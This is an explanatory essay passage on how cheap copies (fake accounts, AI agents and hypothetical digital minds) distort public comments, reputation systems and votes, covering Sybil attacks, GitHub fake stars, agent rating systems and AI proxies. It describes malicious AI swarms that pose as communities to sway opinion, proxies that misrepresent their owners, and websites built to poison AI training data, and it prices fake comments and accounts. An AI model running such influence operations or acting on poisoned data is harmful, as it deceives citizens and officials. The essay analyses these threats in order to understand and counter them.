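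Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether a response came from a real person, because many real people use AI to write. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3 percent of respondents said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory that saw clear signs of AI in up to 45 percent of submissions. Some of those may have come from AI agents, but if agents make up less than 1 percent of respondents on most platforms, nearly all AI-written answers there come from humans who wanted help. The same is probably true of many letters to officials. A filter for AI text would then exclude far more real people than invented ones, and would miss forged letters typed by humans.

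Excluding AI-written comments might silence the people who find commenting hardest. Someone who struggles with written English, or has never read a regulation, can explain a problem to a chatbot and get a clear letter. A carer or shift worker may have ten minutes to spare but be unable to attend a hearing. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, says that online comments brought in such people, as well as people with disabilities. Businesses can already pay lawyers to write for them, and people don't generally regard those letters as fake.

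Groups that oppose fake letters also run mass campaigns. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* condemns fake AI-written letters and invites supporters to send a letter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill on computer-generated comments, calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process".

Officials have to ask the supposed senders whether they consented in order to find padding. The South Coast staff did this, but they asked too few people. They would have needed about 100 replies to estimate the false share to within ten percentage points. Only 3 percent of people answered, so the staff would have had to write to about 3,300, and the estimate would still have been unreliable if forgery victims were more likely to reply. Telephoning a smaller random sample, and calling back those who did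 not answer, would have given the board a better idea of how many of the 20,000 supposed senders had written to it.

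## What happens to ratings and reputations when new accounts are nearly free?

A seller's rating also combines many people's opinions, but it builds up over months or years and stays attached to one account. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) lists Sybil attacks among the main threats to reputation systems, since people can use extra accounts to praise their main one. It also lists whitewashing, which is abandoning an account with a bad reputation and starting again under a new one. A whitewasher needs only one new account at a time, so limiting bulk registration does little to prevent whitewashing.

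### Why newcomers have to pay

In the 1990s a woman joined an online support group and pretended to have an eating disorder. After members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, then others, and was last reported to be dying of AIDS. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use this case to introduce the general question of how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can freely change names.

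In one model, players in a large population meet in random pairs. If both are honest, each gains 1 point. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it.

If names are permanent, players can sustain honesty by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in the next. If names are free, a cheater can avoid the punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

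Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers must put up with being cheated some of the time by established players. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, then by their formula established players must cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time. Someone who returns under a new name then does about 1.11 points worse in the next round than if they had kept the old one. They have a 90 percent chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the gain from cheating.

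Honest newcomers are treated the same way as returning cheats, because nobody can tell the two apart. In this example, they lose about 0.05 points on average in their first round, instead of gaining the 1 point they would get in a community that trusted them. They later recover half the difference by cheating newcomers themselves. Overall, players lose about 5 percent of what they could have earned, or 14 percent if a quarter of them leave after each round. The loss is greatest for people who stay only briefly.

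Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can treat newcomers appreciably better if the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. An old name must be worth enough that nobody wants to abandon it. The least wasteful way to ensure this is to let established players take from newcomers, because the established players then gain part of what the newcomers lose. Allowing this only after a round in which someone cheated would barely help newcomers in a large population. If 10,000 players each cheat by accident once in a thousand rounds, only about one round in 22,000 is free of cheating.

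Some trading communities expect newcomers to take the risk of going first. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. When strangers swapped cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, but a fee that is trivial for some people is prohibitive for others. Suppose money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating and registering again would be equivalent to a loss of about 111 points for a poor newcomer. Ten rounds of honest play are worth only 10 points, so the poor would stay out.

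Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that is free but irreplaceable. An intermediary would issue each person one such name for a particular setting, such as an auction site or a family of support groups. Using cryptography, it could certify the name without seeing it, so nobody could connect the name to the person. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so honest people would choose the irreplaceable kind and could be trusted from the start. Personhood credentials are a later version of this idea.

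The intermediary has to know who already has a name, which makes it a central authority of the kind Douceur thought unavoidable. Someone could also get a second name by borrowing a friend's identity. The intermediary must also decide how widely each name applies. If one name covers every online auction, a bad reputation is harder to escape, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys has to use the same name for both.

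### Copying the whole network

An irreplaceable name would also prevent self-praise, but few websites can issue one. Many instead give more weight to praise from well-regarded accounts. PageRank, the method that made Google's search engine successful, does this for web pages by scoring a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. With this weighting, a thousand new accounts that nobody trusts should have little influence.

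Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, defines a reputation measure as a rule that gives each account a score based on a map of who trusts whom. A measure is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on the accounts' names. It is rank-Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their rank by creating more accounts and dividing among them the trust they already receive. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric measure is rank-Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

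The proof works by copying the network. Suppose a network has 100 accounts, and the attacker's account ranks 60th. The attacker creates 100 more accounts that trust one another in exactly the same pattern as the originals. The network now has two identical halves with no links between them. One of the new accounts occupies the same position in its half as the top-ranked account does in the original half, so a symmetric measure must give both the same score. The attacker now has an account tied for first without having won anyone's trust. Loiseau adds that the theorem holds even if attackers can create only one extra account each.

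A measure can avoid the theorem by starting from a particular account that the user trusts, often the user's own. The two halves of the map are then no longer equivalent, because no chain of trust leads from that account to the copies. *MeritRank* (2022) explains that such a measure gives an account a positive score only if a path leads to it from the starting account. The attacker therefore has to win a real person's trust, as with SybilGuard.

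One measure of this kind, called max-flow, treats each link as a pipe that can carry a limited amount of trust. An account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting account. If honest accounts extend 5 units of trust to the attacker, none of the attacker's accounts can score more than 5, however they are connected, but a thousand of them can score 5 each. In file-sharing networks, members do favours for accounts with good scores, so a thousand accounts with modest scores could collect a thousand favours. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, consider this a serious weakness.

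Stannat and colleagues say max-flow protects rankings, but Loiseau says it does not, and a small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting account gives 5 units of trust to the attacker and 4 to a rival, and the attacker gives the rival 3. The rival leads by 7 to 5. The attacker then splits into two unlinked accounts, one that receives trust and one that gives it. The 3 units can no longer reach the rival, who drops to 4 and falls behind. Loiseau reports that PathRank, which uses only the shortest path from the start, resists this trick. Under PathRank, an account's links can affect only accounts farther from the start than itself.

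With these measures, each user may see different scores, so a shop cannot show a single score beside a product unless it picks the starting account for everybody. Newcomers whom nobody yet trusts have no score, which is another way of putting them at a disadvantage until they earn trust.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) tries a different defence, which scores each account by the weakest of several signals. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank once they cheated more than a little, because inflating one signal did not raise the others. But honest accounts' rankings also matched the quality of their work less closely.

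### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub, the main website for sharing software, lets users give a project a star. Programmers often look at the number of stars when choosing software, and some investors do when choosing companies. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Its software looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days. Merchants who sell stars promise quick delivery, so their accounts tend to star a project at about the same time, even when each account looks realistic.

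The search found about 6 million suspicious stars. Some had gone to popular projects that probably never bought any, perhaps because the merchants wanted their accounts to look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only projects where suspicious stars made up more than half of one month's total and more than a tenth of the all-time total. That left 3.81 million stars from about 301,000 accounts on 18,617 projects. These were only 1.2 percent of all stars, but in July 2024 about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign behind it.

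The detector found 81 percent of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90 percent of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Of the accounts it flagged, 57 percent had disappeared, compared with 3.5 percent of a random sample. The project figures are strong evidence that something was wrong with most of the flagged projects, though GitHub may have deleted many for spreading malware rather than buying stars. The evidence about the accounts is less certain, and about 15 percent of them also posted code and created projects, much as real programmers do.

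Fake stars seem to work best for frauds that need only a few days. About 84 percent of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, and many posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. One that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect. For projects that lasted longer, a 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars. After two months the association turned negative. This doesn't prove that fake stars drive people away, because developers who buy stars may also neglect their software.

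Anyone can read the detector's rules, so a merchant could try to evade it with smaller groups or slower delivery. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observed that many reputation systems are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious. GitHub has some of that information, such as internet addresses, which He and colleagues could not see.

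Limiting each person to one account would not end the trade in stars, because real programmers trade them too. Some join exchanges whose members star one another's projects, and the OceanBase project offered gifts to people who starred it. He et al. also count these stars as fake, since they express no real interest in the software. The gifts are more like the alleged refunds for Hugo Award voters than like a Sybil attack.

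### When the account holders are AI agents

Some AI agents now choose and pay for online services with little human involvement. An agent may need to buy data or computing from a provider it has never dealt with, and a proposed standard called ERC-8004 would help it choose. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the standard keeps public lists on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. One list gives each agent a number, and another stores ratings from its clients. The standard bars owners and operators from rating their own agents. But this only blocks addresses known to belong to them, so an owner can open another address and post a rating from there. Owners can also transfer an agent's registration to somebody else, so a fraudster might buy one that already has good ratings.

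These lists opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports a study of three blockchains by Xiong and colleagues, in which more than 98 percent of ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Ratings are so scarce that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, and a single false rating can outweigh everything else known about an agent.

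In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose using payments instead of ratings. Post, Shah and Mislove had earlier proposed a similar system for human marketplaces, which would count a sale as safe only if enough trust could flow between buyer and seller through past transactions. In Anduin, trust flows from the buyer to a provider the buyer has already paid, then to that provider's other customers, and on to new providers those customers have paid.

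An attacker can invent customers who pay the attacker's own service, and those payments cost only transaction fees because the money comes back. But the fake customers count only if they also pay a provider the real buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score cannot exceed the amount spent this way. Someone who spends $10 gets at most $10 worth of reputation, whether through one fake customer or a thousand.

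The researchers tested the idea on x402, a payment system for agents. It handled 66 million payments worth $6.1 million between March and August 2026. For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, the researchers checked how often each method had ranked that provider first. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Method of ranking providers | Ranked the buyer's next choice first | Cost of topping every list |
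|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Amount spent by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Counting all customers looks secure only because the leading provider is so far ahead, and an attacker could enter the top ten for $848. Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers does, but cheating it costs 23 times as much. But an agent's next choice is not necessarily a good one, so the prediction test measures popularity among similar buyers more than quality.

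The protection is also weaker for individual buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could top that buyer's list for $291. Ramji and colleagues, who did the research at the digital currency company Circle, assume that the attacker runs none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker might violate this assumption by first selling the buyer a cheap, genuine service. The fake customers could then pay for that service, and their money would return to the attacker. Buyers with no payment history get no rankings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting them with a list of vetted providers.

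## How could copyable agents concentrate political influence?

Anduin stops attackers from gaining more reputation than they pay for, which may be good enough in a market. In politics, giving people equal voices is supposed to prevent influence in proportion to spending. Cheap copies could let people buy such influence in several ways, some much better documented than others.

### Buying a larger share of the count

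Suppose 1,000 people support a proposal and 9,000 oppose it. The supporters have $10,000 to spend on padding, and the opponents have $1,000. Let h₁ and h₂ be the honest voices on each side, b₁ and b₂ the budgets, and p the price per voice. The supporters' share of the padded count is then

(h₁ + b₁/p) / (h₁ + h₂ + (b₁ + b₂)/p).

At $100 a voice, the supporters can add only 100, and their share rises from 10 percent to 11. At $1 their share is 52 percent, and at one cent it is 90 percent. As the price approaches zero, the honest voices become a negligible part of the count, and each side's share approaches its share of the money, which is 91 percent for the supporters. These figures assume that both sides cheat and nobody catches them. If only one side cheats, its share approaches 100 percent however small its budget, so falling prices help those willing to cheat as well as those with more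 money.

The text of a comment now costs almost nothing. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Woolf (2026) traces the prices of OpenAI's small Luna models in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, came out in September at $0.10 and $0.50. Generating a 300-token comment (a little over 200 words) from 1,000 tokens of instructions would have cost 0.28 cents in June and 0.025 cents in September. At the September price, a dollar buys 4,000 comments, each worded differently. A hired writer who earned $15 an hour and spent ten minutes on each would cost 10,000 times as much.

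Giving each comment a separate identity costs more. Many websites text a code to anyone who opens an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies them to 8.5 million accounts, one for each fake comment in the broadband industry's 2017 campaign.

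| What the money buys | Price each | Price of 8.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Comment written by GPT-6 Luna | $0.00025 | $2,125 |
| Comment written by GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model | $0.025 | $212,500 |
| Phone check passed, UK | $0.10 | $850,000 |
| Phone check passed, US | $0.26 | $2.2 million |
| Phone check passed, Japan | $4.93 | $41.9 million |
| Comment in the 2017 campaign, with a real person's name | $0.49 | $4.2 million |

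At US prices, passing the phone check costs about 1,000 times as much as writing the comment with the cheaper model. Names were probably the main expense in 2017 too, since the campaign needed only a few templates and paid its contractors to recruit people. But on a website that asks only for a name and never checks it, fake submissions cost little more than the text.

Some fake accounts cost more than the listed price because verification fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, an accepted account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Comments and likes cost less because a seller can reuse the same accounts for many customers. Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* cites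 a finding that €10 buys 200 comments or 10,000 likes. That is five euro cents a comment, at most half the price of many new accounts.

The researchers attribute Japan's high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. This suggests that identity checks can make fake accounts far more expensive, but a high price in one country helps only if the buyer needs a number from that country. An account registered in Russia can post about a US election on Facebook without most readers noticing where it was registered. Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so fake accounts there need local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices for new accounts rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The pattern fits a rise in demand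 from political campaigns, though the index doesn't record who buys the accounts or how they use them.

### Swarms that imitate a community

A batch of fake accounts can inflate a total but may not persuade anyone who reads the posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could both inflate totals and persuade readers. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which is how investigators found them.

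Such a swarm would map who talks to whom, then place agents in separate communities and have them argue for the same position in each community's own terms. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so a reader who sees the same opinion from gardeners, churchgoers and football fans may conclude that most people share it. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response.

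Running such agents costs more than registering them. Suppose each one reads 100,000 tokens a day and writes 5,000. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that costs about 1.25 cents a day, so after three weeks the computing has cost more than a US phone check. A thousand agents would cost about $260 to register and $4,600 a year to run. A small campaign group could afford this, and a government could afford a million agents.

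Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people to keep choosing the strategy and supplying local knowledge while AI systems write, translate and maintain the false identities. Operations in which people direct AI systems already exist. In one state-backed campaign, the number of articles rose when the operators adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The Cambridge researchers also mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

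Small groups can get the tools to do this. Olejnik (2025) showed in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models on ordinary hardware could write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented character. The choice of character affected the messages more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they kept more closely to the character's ideology and produced more extreme content. Olejnik points out that this consistency could also help investigators detect such messages.

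Even a well-run swarm might change few minds. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that human operators were too slow and expensive to adapt as a swarm could. Their reply is plausible, but they don't show that a swarm has done better. There is a stronger case that swarms can inflate counts, because an account can add to a total even if it persuades nobody.

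A swarm may also not need to persuade the general public. About 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. In their study of Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues note that the connected minority includes many journalists, politicians and civil servants, who may treat social media as a guide to national opinion. A swarm could mislead them while most of the country never saw its posts. Radio and word of mouth could then spread the false impression to people who are offline, without the clues that might have exposed it. Those people are harder for a swarm to reach directly, though.

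### A million voices worth about ten

A short calculation shows how little a swarm's agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose n voices each estimate some quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two voices have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent voices has an error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices, meaning how many independent voices would carry as much information:

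m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A million voices with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to almost exactly ten independent voices. Adding more copies would barely raise that number, because the effective number of voices, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers.

| Correlation between errors | 10 voices are worth | 1,000 voices are worth | 1 million voices are worth |
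|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The lower two rows use correlations measured among AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

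Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three companies' models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro tested models from the GPT-4o generation. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes won't necessarily be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong.

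A majority vote among models that make the same mistakes can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

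People's errors are correlated too. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so by the same formula even a million of them would be worth only three to ten independent ones. That is still several times what the three companies' models are worth, and copies of a single model probably resemble one another more closely than models from different companies do. Giving each copy a different character makes the letters look more varied but adds no evidence, because the padder invented the characters.

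Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much a block of copies can damage an honest vote. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent voters, each right 51 percent of the time, the majority was right 97.7 percent of the time. The right side won by 200 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Now add 1,000 identical copies that all vote the same way and are also right 51 percent of the time. When the copies are wrong, the independent voters can overrule them only if they favor the right side by more than 1,000 votes, which is eight standard deviations above the average. The copies cast just 9 percent of the votes but decide almost every outcome, so the majority is right only 51 percent of the time. Even 200 copies would cut the majority's reliability to about 75 percent.

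More accurate copies would not necessarily solve the problem. A block of 1,000 copies that was right 90 percent of the time would be far more accurate than any single voter, but the majority would still be right less often than it was without the block. Real electorates are less reliable than the one Condorcet modeled because people share mistakes, so a very accurate model might improve some decisions. But it could do that by giving everyone its answer once, without casting 1,000 votes.

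This argument applies only to questions with a right answer, not to votes on whose interests should prevail.

### AI proxies for real citizens

Copies can also concentrate influence when no one inflates the count and every agent represents a consenting citizen. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent trained on their opinions and values. The agents would read every bill and vote as their owners would wish, and owners could step in on any question. Citizens could then govern themselves directly without having to study every bill.

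AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes a similar case. Elected officials learn very little about what each voter wants, and ballot initiatives usually allow only yes or no. An AI proxy could express a much more detailed opinion and ask its owner when unsure. It could also help people who rarely take part because they lack time or money. The excerpt presents AI advice on how to vote as the nearer prospect and calls voting by AI proxy far more speculative.

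The danger to equal influence comes from shared errors. Suppose ten million citizens vote through AI proxies, and 52 percent of them oppose a bill. If 5 percent of the proxies misread their owners at random, 260,000 opponents' votes become votes in favour, and 240,000 supporters' votes become votes against. The errors nearly cancel, and the bill still fails by about 360,000 votes. But if the proxies share a model that misreads 5 percent of opponents and no supporters, the bill passes by 120,000 votes, with roughly half as many errors as in the random case.

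A company that supplied 40 percent of the proxies could reverse this result by changing about one in ten of its opposing votes. One software update would be enough, and each owner would see only their own agent's vote. The company might not intend the change, since a new model can interpret vague instructions differently from the old one. Checking that each citizen had only one proxy would not help, because the count of persons would be correct.

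An outsider could also influence the proxies through what they read. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network of pro-Kremlin websites, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains and gets few human visitors. They infer that its main purpose is to feed the programs that collect training data for AI models. Lavi worries that a false story could mislead millions of political proxies at once, because they would get most of their information from digital media.

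In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys report on a public trial of AI proxies on Habermolt, a platform they launched in 2026. Each agent interviewed its user, then joined online discussions where it was confident it could represent that user. The agents proposed compromise statements and ranked one another's proposals, and the highest-ranked statement won. Users could at any time correct what their agent had said, and the platform would recalculate the result.

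Getting users to return proved at least as hard as representing them well. Low and Duys tried e-mailing people whichever of their agent's positions they were most likely to disagree with. They warn that an agent whose user never corrects it comes to reflect the company that built the underlying model. The opening interview can also steer people. A parent asked about children's mental health online leans towards banning social media for under-15s, but a question about state control of teenagers pushes the same parent the other way. The ranking tended to favour bland statements that nobody objected to. One person could also have sent several agents and so been counted more than once.

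This experience supports the worry about model providers more than it supports Lavi's hope that owners would stay in charge. Users might take more care with a binding vote than with an online discussion, but many citizens already ignore elections.

Some objections would remain even if every proxy were accurate. People often change their minds when they have to explain themselves to someone who disagrees, and those who send a proxy miss that chance. Losers also need to see how a decision was made in order to accept it, and few people could check why ten million agents voted as they did, whereas anyone can follow a count of raised hands. These objections are weaker when proxies only advise, or when they speak for people who would otherwise have no voice. Low and Duys defend their system on the second ground, citing tenants who cannot attend the meeting that sets their rent.

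Lavi's greatest worry is that leaders, who would have to build the system and then give up power to it, might instead keep control of the agents. Lavi answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that politics is already heading somewhere so bad that even a small chance of success is worth taking. But the wager leaves out the possibility that a proxy system in the wrong hands could leave citizens with less power than they have now.

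### What copying adds to advertising and lobbying

Money bought political influence long before AI. Companies hire lobbyists, pay for advertisements and fund sympathetic research. Even without fake comments, officials would hear more from a gas company than from any one of its customers, so it is reasonable to ask whether cheap copies make much difference.

Copyable agents probably add little influence in elections with a reliable voter roll and real penalties, where advertising remains the more obvious way to spend money. But where officials or the press rely on unchecked totals, a campaign can use copies to raise the total without persuading anyone. Suppose an advertisement costs $20 for every thousand people who see it, and one in a thousand then writes to an official. Each letter costs the campaign $20 and expresses a real person's opinion. A fake account costs 26 cents at US prices,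 and nobody has to agree with the message. Copying also hides who is paying. An official who meets a lobbyist usually knows which side is paying and can allow for it, but a padded total looks like evidence of public opinion.

Counting people has also let those with little money compete with those who have a lot. A residents' group that cannot afford a lobbyist can still fill a hall or collect 5,000 signatures. If the number of signatures also depends on spending, the group loses its main advantage. That loss is a better reason for concern than the amount spent on padding the count, which may always be small compared with the cost of lobbying.

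AI agents could also reduce political inequality by making lobbying cheaper. A residents' group could have an agent read a 400-page draft rule, find the clause that affects its street and help write a detailed objection. Because agencies must answer new arguments, that objection could have more influence than a thousand extra signatures. Nobody yet knows whether agents will help such groups more than they help the organisations that already dominate politics.

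Padding can harm poorer groups even when it fools no one. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood social media, users and ranking algorithms will fall back on signs of status such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Ordinary people would then get less attention, whether or not the posts had persuaded anyone. Officials might react in much the same way to letters and petitions. An official who no longer believes the totals can still meet lobbyists in person, so groups that can't afford lobbyists and relied on their numbers would lose the most influence.

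## What if the copies themselves had a claim to vote?

Officials can remove fake accounts or hired agents from a count without wronging anybody, because these copies are only tools. That might change if the copies were persons. Philosophers mostly discuss two kinds of digital mind that could qualify. The first, an emulation or "em", would be software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and feel as that person did. The economist Robin Hanson described a society of ems in *The Age of Em* (2016). The second would be an AI system with experiences and interests of its own. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system has experiences.

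### From interests to votes

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them justifies it. An AI system with the full range of human experience would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so it would deserve the same consideration. Some people object that software can't be a person because anyone can duplicate it. Schwitzgebel replies that some AI systems might depend on processes too fragile to copy, and that the objection overrates uniqueness. The second reply seems right, because people alive today would not lose their rights if someone invented a machine that duplicated humans.

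A being can deserve moral consideration without having a right to vote. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the New York University philosopher says that rights come from having interests, while duties come from being able to reason about how one's actions affect others. He also distinguishes the rights people have as persons, which they keep wherever they go, from the political rights of citizens. A tourist has a right not to be attacked but cannot vote in the host country. Digital minds who lived permanently under a country's laws would have a stronger claim to vote than a tourist, because those laws would affect their interests for life.

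Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build systems that might be persons before anyone can tell whether they are. Sebo would give some moral weight to any system with a non-negligible chance of mattering, and says that even a one in a thousand risk can deserve attention. That approach works badly for votes. Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of being a person, and each of its million copies gets a thousandth of a vote as a compromise. Because the copies are alike, probably all of them are persons or none is. Either a million persons would share 1,000 votes, or machines with no interests would get 1,000 votes.

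### Three principles in conflict

Suppose the doubt is settled and some digital minds are persons. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that principles most democracies accept would then be hard to combine. Three of them matter for elections:

- **Equal standing:** a person's moral status does not depend on whether their mind runs on neurons or chips, or on whether they began life by birth or by copying.
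- **One vote each:** every adult person has one vote, and all votes have the same weight.
- **Freedom to reproduce:** persons may create as many new persons as they like.

If copying is instant and copies share their creator's politics, anyone who can pay for enough copies can win an election while respecting all three principles. A country could accept that result, but equal votes are supposed to stop people from buying power, so a country that wants this protection must weaken at least one principle. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must "modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

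If 60 people in an electorate of 100 oppose a proposal and 40 support it, the supporters can pass it by 61 votes to 60 by making 21 copies of themselves. The opponents can reverse this with two copies of their own, the supporters can answer with two more, and so on until one side runs out of money. If the supporters can afford 1,000 copies and the opponents 900, the proposal passes by 1,040 votes to 960, and the original 100 people make up 5 percent of the electorate.

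The race can also be pure waste. If everyone on both sides makes ten copies, the proposal still fails in the same proportions, 660 to 440, but there are eleven times as many people to support. Deleting the copies after the vote, as someone might delete the fake accounts used to pad a petition, would kill them. They need hardware and electricity for as long as they live, and they have a claim on public funds. A budget that paid the original 100 people $20,000 each would pay 2,000 people $1,000 each, which might keep an em running but would not feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income, and add that a digital supermajority would be entitled to control transfer payments and property law.

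### Why copying is different from having children

Birth rates already change electorates, and democracies do not take votes away from large families, so treating copies differently may seem unfair.

Births change an electorate much more slowly, however. Suppose couples on the smaller side of the 60–40 electorate have four children each, and couples on the larger side have two. If the children all vote as their parents did, the smaller side will lead 80 to 60 once they have replaced their parents. This takes decades, during which the larger side can compromise, win people over or have more children of its own.

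Children also disagree with their parents. If a quarter of the children on each side switch, the lead shrinks from 20 votes to 10. But a copy begins with all its creator's opinions, and a faction could choose to copy only its most loyal members.

Raising a child also costs so much that hardly anyone would do it to gain a vote. Suppose, for illustration, that raising a child costs $250,000 and running a copy costs $1,000 a year. Then 21 extra votes would cost $5.25 million through children and $21,000 in the first year through copies.

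In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford asked how democracy might work among ems. One contributor compared copying to one ethnic group outgrowing its neighbours, but a thousand times faster, and said that even the slow version leads people to kill each other. Another pointed out that children's politics already correlate strongly with their parents'. The objection about birth rates is partly right, because births can cause the same kind of conflict. Democracies cope because the change is slow and nobody can arrange it for a particular election.

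Shulman and Bostrom use a similar comparison to test whether a special rule for digital minds is unfair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict how often they did it. A comparable restriction on digital minds would then be a response to how fast they can reproduce, and need not reflect contempt for what they are made of.

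### A vote for every copy

A country could give every copy a vote. This would respect digital minds as equals, and copies that have lived apart for years are different people. But it would be unfair to anyone who cannot copy themselves, including every biological human, and it would reward whoever owns the most hardware.

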